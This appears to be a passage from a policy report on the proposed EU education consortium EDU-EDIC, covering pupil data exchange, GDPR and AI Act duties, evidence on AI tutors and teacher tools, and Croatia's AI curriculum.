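EDU-EDIC could collect all pupils' records in one database, or it could let national systems send each other only the records that schools request. A single database is simpler to explain. If a pupil moved from Croatia to another country, her new school would look up her record in The Hague, and could do so even if the Croatian system was down for maintenance.

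Direct exchange is much more secure than a central database. The eight countries have roughly 25 million pupils. If one in a thousand moved between them each year (an invented rate), the central database would store 25 million records to serve 25,000 transfers. A leak could expose all of these records, including those of the 99.9% of pupils who had not moved. With direct exchange, other countries never receive the records of pupils who have not moved.

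With direct exchange, a criminal who took over the Slovenian connection could request thousands of Croatian records, and each request would look genuine. Croatia could limit the damage by setting a daily maximum. If Slovenian schools normally asked for five records a day, for example, the system could stop at 50 and alert someone at CARNET.

A central database would require only one connection per country, but most of the saving in cost comes from the common format. Without it, each of the eight countries would need software to read the records of the seven others, which makes 56 conversions. With a common format, each country needs one conversion for outgoing records and one for incoming records, or 16 in total, with or without a central database. Direct exchange does require each country to keep its own connection running, which is a relatively heavier burden for Croatia and Slovenia than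 for France.

Direct exchange would also give Croatia more control. If it suspected misuse, it could cut off one connection within minutes and keep the others open. With a central database, it would depend on the operator to block access, and if it left the consortium, it would have to trust that the operator had deleted Croatia's data.

The consortium would still need some central services, such as a directory of national connections, a list of valid keys and a site for testing software, but none of these has to contain pupils' names. This combination looks like the best starting point for EDU-EDIC. The Commission's phrase "secure data exchange mechanisms" also describes it better than it describes a shared database.

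### What the GDPR requires for children's data

Under the GDPR, which covers both adults and children, children deserve specific protection because they may be less aware of the risks. Ana's schools may use her record for her education but not, for instance, to advertise a summer camp. Her old school must send only the data her new school needs, and both must keep the data accurate and secure. Information addressed to Ana must be in language a 12-year-old can understand.

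Some data, such as information about health and religious beliefs, need extra protection. Ana's grade in religious education would suggest her family's faith, and the new school has no use for the grade because Slovenian state schools do not teach a religion in this way. The school does need to know about a severe nut allergy before her first lunch, but it might be safer to get this information from her parents than from an old record.

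Before such a service starts, its operators would almost certainly have to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of how the service could harm the people whose data it processes and how to prevent that harm. The GDPR requires one when processing is likely to pose a high risk to people, and a system that handles children's data on a large scale across borders very likely meets that condition.

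If an online service relies on a child's own consent, the child must be at least 16 in Croatia, 15 in Slovenia and 13 in Belgium. Younger children need a parent's approval. A shared learning app that relied on consent would have to apply the right limit in each country. School records mostly avoid this problem because the law requires schools to keep them.

That legal duty also limits what families can demand. The GDPR's right to data portability lets people receive their data in a machine-readable form and take them elsewhere. But it covers only data processed by automated means on the basis of consent or a contract, not data that a public school needs for its public task. Ana's parents can ask for a copy of her record and have errors corrected, but they probably cannot use the portability right to make the old school deliver the record in a common format. To offer portability for school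 records, EDU-EDIC will need national laws or agreements that go further than the GDPR.

### Who is responsible when countries share a service

If each school decides which records to send and EDU-EDIC only transports them on the school's instructions, the schools are controllers and the consortium is a processor. Depending on national law, a ministry may be the controller instead. The parties need a data processing agreement. If the consortium discovers a leak, it must promptly tell the controllers, who then have to decide whether to notify their national authorities.

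The consortium would have more responsibility if it helped decide why and how the service used the data. For example, if the assembly agreed that EDU-EDIC should also analyse transfers to find out how many pupils fall behind after moving, the consortium and the bodies that took part in the decision could become joint controllers. They would have to agree on who informs families, answers requests and handles complaints, and tell families the main points of the agreement. Ana's parents could still turn to any of them.

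If a leak harmed Ana, she could claim full compensation from any controller or processor that was partly at fault. That organisation would then have to recover the others' shares from them. A Croatian school with a small budget could therefore face a claim for a mistake made mostly by other organisations, so the countries should agree in advance on who pays.

Oversight would also be divided. One national authority usually leads cross-border cases involving large companies, but not cases where public bodies carry out public tasks. AZOP and its Slovenian counterpart would probably each examine their own country's side, and the Dutch authority might examine the consortium. With three authorities involved, tracing a leak could take even longer than it has in Croatia since June 2026, unless every system keeps logs that the others can read.

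### What "responsible reuse" could permit

Schools collect grades to teach and certify pupils. Reuse means using the same data for another purpose, and the Commission has not explained which uses it considers responsible.

Exchanging pupil data is easiest to defend when it is for statistics. A ministry might want to know whether pupils who move between countries do worse in mathematics the following year, which requires totals but no names. The GDPR generally treats statistics and research as compatible with the purpose for which the data were collected, provided there are safeguards such as replacing names with codes. ALL DIGITAL's *EDUDATA* (2026) describes a project on rules for this kind of use, which runs from March 2026 to March 2029 to design and test a model for using school data at national and EU level. EDU-EDIC will probably have to make its first decisions about data before the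 project ends.

Removing names is often not enough to make data anonymous. For example, a file might list pupils' grades with their school, class, sex and month of birth. In a class with ten girls, each girl has about a 46% chance of being the only one born in her month, if birthdays are spread evenly over the year. A classmate who knows that month could then find her grades. With full dates of birth, the chance rises to almost 98%. The GDPR still applies to a file if people can recognise individual pupils in it.

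Using the data to train AI is harder to justify. A company might want millions of answers to mathematics exercises to train its software to recognise common mistakes. This could be useful, especially for Croatian and Slovenian, which have less material than English. But pupils gave those answers because a teacher told them to, and improving a company's product is a different purpose. The company would need its own legal basis for using the data, and the school would need one for sharing it.

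Personal data can also be difficult to delete once a model has been trained on it. If the company trained a model on Ana's essay about her parents' divorce, the model might still reproduce parts of the essay after the company deleted it. The European Data Protection Board concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that authorities have to examine each case.

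EDU-EDIC could reduce these risks by starting with exercise answers that contain no free text and no link to a pupil. For more sensitive material, approved researchers could work on a secure public server and take away only checked results. Companies would get less data, and some would find the checks slow. For essays, messages and notes about behaviour, the consortium would do better to exclude commercial training, at least until it can show that a model does not reveal what individual children wrote.

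## AI tools for pupils and teachers

EDU-EDIC has aims for AI but no product so far. The European Commission named no tutor, grading tool or language model in its announcement. According to News.at's *EU-Kommission will KI-Infrastruktur in Schulen ausbauen* (2026), a report by the Austrian news agency APA, the Commission wants schools to have access to trustworthy European AI tools. The report does not specify who would make them.

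Judith Tielen, the Dutch minister, came closest to giving an example. She mentioned AI-supported reviewing of schoolwork, but only as a kind of new classroom software, not as a plan for a shared tool.

### What a school AI service consists of

Suppose that one evening Luka, a sixth-grader in Osijek, asks an AI tutor run by the consortium how to add a half and a third.

Luka's login shows that he is a pupil, so the service applies the settings for his age. A filter checks his message for signs of danger, such as a hint of self-harm. The service then searches Croatian textbooks for a passage on adding fractions and sends it to a language model, with Luka's question and an instruction to start with a hint. The model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to write by predicting one short piece after another. A second filter checks its reply before Luka sees it. The next day, his teacher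 can see that several pupils had trouble with common denominators.

Countries could share much of this, though every part leaves some work for Croatia.

| Part | What countries could share | What Croatia would have to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language model | The model and the cost of adapting it | Check its Croatian |
| Hosting | Servers and technical staff | Connect AAI@EduHr and decide where pupils' data may go |
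| Curriculum material | Search software and a common file format | Supply textbooks and get publishers' permission |
| Filters and age limits | Software that detects harmful content | Add Croatian slang, helplines and legal ages |
| Teacher controls | The settings and reports | Decide who may read pupils' conversations |
| Testing | Methods, and many questions in maths and science | Write questions in Croatian and on Croatian history and literature |

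The leading commercial models write fluent Croatian, and the remaining language problems are mostly matters of detail. Croatian, Bosnian and Serbian are so similar that a model can easily mix them up. For example, it might call a denominator *imenilac*, as Serbian textbooks do, instead of the Croatian *nazivnik*. A teacher would notice at once, but a pupil already struggling with fractions may think it is a new concept. A model makes fewer such mistakes if it searches Croatian textbooks before answering. CARNET could start with the material in Edutorij, its own library, while it negotiates with commercial publishers.

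Croatian also costs a little more to process because models split text into pieces called tokens, and a Croatian sentence usually needs more of them than its English translation. If 150,000 pupils, about a third of the total, each asked ten questions a day on 175 school days, they would ask 262.5 million questions a year. At a hypothetical price of a tenth of a cent per question, Croatia would pay about €260,000 a year, and at one cent €2.6 million. Similar homework hours would limit the savings from sharing servers, because six of the eight countries are in the same time zone and Finland and Greece are only an hour ahead. The servers would be busy in the early evening and mostly idle at night.

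Pooling helps more with testing. If testers send 300 dangerous requests and the filter catches them all, they can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than 1 in 100. If it catches all of 10,000 requests, that upper limit falls to about 3 in 10,000. Eight countries together could write 10,000 requests more easily than Croatia could alone, though a filter that passes the test in French may still miss dangerous requests in Croatian.

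Age limits are one reason for schools to have their own service. Many commercial chatbots do not accept children under 13, which excludes Luka, who is 12. A school service could legally admit him and apply stricter settings than it would for an 18-year-old.

Teachers might want to switch the tutor off during a test, restrict it to hints or see which questions their class asks. Showing them the questions is delicate, because a pupil may tell the tutor about trouble at home that he would not want his maths teacher to read. A reasonable compromise would be a summary for the whole class, with an alert only for serious danger. Xinhua's *EU unveils education package to tackle declining skills, teacher shortages* (2026) reported that the Commission has proposed a Teachers Agenda that stresses teachers' agency in deciding how schools use AI. The Council has not yet adopted it, and as a recommendation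 it would not bind Croatia.

### What ALT-EDIC and OpenEuroLLM could supply

EDU-EDIC could turn to ALT-EDIC, the language technology consortium, for the language model. All of EDU-EDIC's founders except Belgium are full members of ALT-EDIC.

ALT-EDIC collects and combines national language data, partly by asking the public to contribute. According to the European Commission's progress report, one ALT-EDIC project is setting up a European centre for evaluating language technologies. The centre could test whether a model confuses Croatian with Serbian. Another project, LLMs4EU, supports fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, carefully chosen set of texts. A Croatian EdTech firm could use fine-tuning to teach a model the vocabulary of Croatian school subjects.

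ALT-EDIC will also give public administrations and small companies easier access to AI services that the Commission has developed, including translation, speech transcription and anonymisation. A school service could use the anonymisation tool to remove names from an essay before the model processes it. Transcription would let a pupil with dyslexia dictate a question, if it is accurate enough with children's voices, which are harder to transcribe than adults'.

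In OpenEuroLLM, the most ambitious of the projects, research organisations and European supercomputing centres are developing a family of open models for all the EU's official languages. The project started in February 2025 with a budget of about €37 million, a small fraction of what the leading American companies spend, so its models will probably be weaker than the best commercial ones. That may not matter much for sixth-grade mathematics homework. CARNET could also run an open model on its own servers, as it does with Moodle.

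CARNET could do the same with an open model from the United States or China. Pupils' questions would then stay in Croatia, but Europe would still depend on a foreign company for the next version. A regional model is another possibility. Researchers in Ljubljana have trained a Slovenian model, GaMS, partly on Croatian, Bosnian and Serbian text. This suggests that Croatia and Slovenia could share some of the work even without the other six countries.

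The Commission's descriptions of ALT-EDIC's projects do not mention schools. ALT-EDIC could give EDU-EDIC a model, data and language tests, but someone would still have to build an AI tutor and test whether pupils learn from it.

### What pupils learn from AI tutors

Pupils are already using AI without waiting for a public service. In 2025, four in ten people aged 16 to 24 in the EU used generative AI for formal education, according to Eurostat figures in the European Commission's *New reports examine how AI and digital technologies are shaping education* (2026). The research review behind that article, the Commission's *Friend or foe?* (2026), found that pupils who engage actively with AI tend to learn more, while those who accept its output uncritically can learn less.

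*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes an experiment at a high school in Turkey that shows how large the difference can be. The researchers randomly assigned classes, with nearly 1,000 pupils in total, to three groups for mathematics practice. One group had only its books and notes. A second could also use a chatbot similar to ordinary ChatGPT. The third had a tutor based on the same model, GPT-4, but with hints written by teachers and instructions not to give away the answer.

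During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those with books alone, and pupils with the AI tutor scored 127% higher. All three groups then took an exam without AI. Compared with the group that had used only books, the chatbot group scored 17% lower and the tutor group scored about the same.

Many pupils with the ordinary chatbot just asked it for the answer. They did not realise that they had learned less, so asking pupils whether they like a tool is a poor way to evaluate it. The better tutor prevented this harm but did not raise exam scores.

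The experiment took place in 2023 and is partly out of date. Without help, the chatbot solved only about half the problems correctly, whereas current models rarely get school mathematics wrong. But a more accurate chatbot makes copying even more tempting, so the main risk probably remains.

Other trials found gains. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) compared a specially designed AI tutor with good classroom teaching for 194 Harvard physics students. Each student took one lesson with the tutor at home and another in class. They learned more with the tutor, by 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations. Even the lower figure would lift an average student above about 77% of the class. This is a very large effect for a teaching method, but it comes from only two lessons, with a test straight after each. Harvard students are also better at working alone than most 12-year-olds,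 so school pupils may gain less.

In a World Bank study, *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone and colleagues (2025) had secondary pupils in Nigeria use Microsoft's chatbot for six weeks in after-school sessions with a teacher present. These pupils scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI than pupils not chosen in the draw for the programme. But the comparison group had no extra lessons, so part of the gain may come from additional time with a teacher.

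*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial by Google and the British company Eedi that is perhaps the most relevant for a European school system. It involved 165 pupils at five secondary schools in the UK. Google's model wrote messages to pupils who had made a mistake in mathematics, and a human tutor checked each message before sending it. The tutors approved 76% of the messages with little or no change. Afterwards, pupils who had received these messages solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for those who had worked with human tutors alone. With so few pupils, the difference could be partly chance, and both companies have an interest in a good result. Still, the trial suggests that a supervised AI tutor can do at least as well as a human one in short written exchanges.

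According to the Commission's review, PISA 2025, the OECD's survey of 15-year-olds, confirmed the review's finding on active and mechanical use. A survey is weaker evidence for this than an experiment, because pupils who copy from AI may have been doing badly before they had it. The review also found that pupils generally learn better with tools made for education than with general-purpose ones. This gives some support for a school service, provided it is more than a rebranded commercial chatbot.

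### What teachers gain

The best evidence on AI tools for teachers concerns time. In December 2024 the Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity, published *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, a trial involving 259 teachers who taught science to 11- to 13-year-olds at 68 secondary schools. Randomly selected schools got ChatGPT and a guide to using it, while teachers at the other schools prepared their lessons without generative AI.

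Teachers with ChatGPT spent 56 minutes a week preparing lessons and materials for these classes, compared with 81 minutes for teachers without it. Independent experts saw no clear difference in quality between the two groups' materials. The saving of 25 minutes a week is welcome but modest, since a teacher who spent an eight-hour day learning to use the tool would need about 19 weeks to recover that time.

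AI can also help less experienced staff to teach better. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang et al., 2024) tested an AI assistant that suggested to American online tutors what to ask a pupil next. The trial involved about 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils. Pupils whose tutors had the assistant were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points among pupils whose tutors were previously rated low. The pupils never talked to the AI, which avoids many of the problems with age limits and copying. A tool for teachers would therefore be a safer first project for EDU-EDIC than an AI tutor for children.

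### Which school uses are high-risk

The EU's AI Act classifies most AI systems by their intended use, and four uses in education count as high-risk. High-risk systems are legal, but the organisations behind them have extra duties. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May, gives details. The examples in the table come from this draft and could still change.

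| Use | High-risk | Outside the category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Admission | Software that assigns children to schools by address and siblings | A chatbot that explains how to apply |
| Grading | A tool that proposes marks which count towards a final grade | A pronunciation tool whose feedback only the pupil uses |
| Placement | A tool that recommends a beginner or advanced class to teachers | Course suggestions that only help pupils plan for themselves |
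| Exam monitoring | Software that watches faces and keystrokes for signs of cheating | A plagiarism check on homework |

A developer cannot avoid the high-risk category by requiring a teacher to approve every result, because human oversight is itself one of the duties for a high-risk system. Some minor tools, such as a program that calculates a weighted average of marks, are exempt even though they serve one of the four uses. This exemption never applies to profiling, which means automatically processing personal data to assess or predict something about a person. A country's responsibility for its own schools under Article 165 does not change the classification.

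Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that infers emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. For example, a company may not sell a school a webcam program that detects bored pupils, even if the parents agree. In earlier guidelines, the Commission limited the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data such as faces and voices, so an AI tutor that infers frustration from a pupil's typed words would probably be legal.

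Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains. The ban is especially relevant to schools because pupils have used such systems against their classmates.

### A homework tutor, an essay grader and a lesson planner

A homework tutor that explains fractions and adjusts the difficulty of its exercises is not high-risk under the draft guidelines, because its feedback supports learning without deciding anything about the pupil's future. It becomes high-risk if it also reports grades at the end of each unit and the teacher uses them for the final grade. It may also be high-risk if it chooses the pupil's next course or module, because that may count as placement.

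An essay grader that proposes marks is high-risk if those marks count towards the final grade. In Croatia they usually would, because teachers base the final grade on the marks they enter in e-Dnevnik during the year. The same software could fall outside the high-risk category if it only commented on drafts. But a company that sold both functions as one product could not treat only the grading function as high-risk, because the Commission assesses connected parts as a single system when together they influence a decision about a pupil.

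A lesson planner is the easiest of the three tools for a school to use. The draft doesn't include one as an example, but a tool that suggests activities for a lesson on volcanoes is not used to admit, grade, place or monitor anyone. The Commission considers the closest example, a tool that checks a teacher's exam for errors and unclear wording, to be exempt. A planner that sorted named pupils into ability groups would need more careful assessment.

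### Who has which duty, and from when

The Act divides most duties between a system's provider and its deployer, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) roughly equates with the developer and the user. If EDU-EDIC hired a company to build an essay grader and released it under the consortium's name, EDU-EDIC would be the provider, even if schools paid nothing. It would have to manage the risks, check the quality of the training data, document how the system works and design it so that a person can oversee it. Before release, it would also have to assess whether the grader meets the Act's requirements, which providers of education systems normally do themselves.

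The Croatian school would be the deployer. It would have to follow the provider's instructions, put a trained person in charge of oversight, keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell pupils that AI is involved in their grades. A public school would also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using the grader. The Act lets schools rely on an existing assessment in similar cases, so CARNET could prepare one for all 1,300 schools to save each from writing its own.

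CARNET would become the provider of the grader, and take on most of the consortium's duties, if it put its own name on the tool or changed it substantially. The Act can also treat a single school as a provider if it uses an ordinary chatbot for final grades, because this gives the chatbot a high-risk purpose that its developer did not intend.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. This amendment took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley, less than a week before the old deadline. The main dates for schools are now:

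- **2 February 2025:** the ban on inferring emotions in schools began.
- **2 August 2026:** the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI began. The amendment did not delay it, as Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, points out.
- **2 December 2027:** the duties for high-risk systems in education begin. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms this date.
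- **2 August 2028:** the duties begin for high-risk AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules.

The delay mostly helps companies that already sell to schools. Systems on the market before the new date generally have to comply only if their developers significantly change the design, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. EDU-EDIC is unlikely to have a grading tool ready before December 2027, so it should design one to meet the full rules from the start.

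### What Croatia already has

Croatia has put more work into teaching pupils about AI than into testing AI tools. In February 2026 CARNET published guidelines for the responsible use of AI in primary and secondary schools, including vocational ones. Cedefop's *Croatia* (2026) describes them as a national framework that recognises AI's benefits and risks. In March the European Commission updated its own ethical guidelines on AI and data for teachers. *European Commission Updates AI Ethics Guidelines to Help Teachers* (Werner, 2026) links the update to the spread of AI tools in classrooms and to new EU rules. Croatian teachers can therefore consult both sets of guidelines, but neither replaces the AI Act or the GDPR.

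CARNET has also written an AI curriculum for every year from the fifth grade to the end of secondary school. It published the last part, for the final two years, on 1 September 2026, as reported in Poslovni dnevnik's *Više umjetne inteligencije u školama*. Pupils learn how AI works, what risks it carries and how it may change future jobs. The course takes 35 hours a year, or 280 hours over all eight years. The curriculum is part of BrAIn, an almost €16 million CARNET project on digital technology in education.

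Few pupils will take the AI course, which is an extracurricular activity in primary schools and an optional subject in secondary schools. In 2025/26, 121 primary and 84 secondary schools offered it, about one in six of Croatia's schools. Bug.hr credits BrAIn with making Croatia one of the few countries in the world with AI in the primary school curriculum. This is true of the written curriculum, but most pupils still finish primary school without taking the course.

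It could nevertheless give Croatia a head start in the Commission's planned pilot of an AI literacy certificate. According to News.at, the certificate will come with competence and learning goals for pupils. If these resemble CARNET's, the 205 schools would be obvious candidates for the pilot.

Croatia also has some influence on future rules through the Council of Europe. Juraj Bilić, who heads BrAIn, is vice-chair of the Council's committee on AI and education. At the meeting that elected him, the committee backed further work on a legal instrument for AI systems in education and discussed how to protect educational data and evaluate educational technology. Both subjects overlap with EDU-EDIC's programme. If the instrument becomes a treaty, it will bind only the countries that ratify it, and EU members will have to apply it alongside the AI Act.

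Croatia lacks evidence from its own classrooms. CARNET does not appear to have published a controlled trial of an AI tutor or of AI help for teachers, and the number of schools that offer a course does not measure what their pupils learn. CARNET could run a trial without waiting for EDU-EDIC. It could recruit 40 schools, give a randomly chosen half of them an AI tutor for a term, and then set all the pupils the same mathematics exam without access to the tutor.
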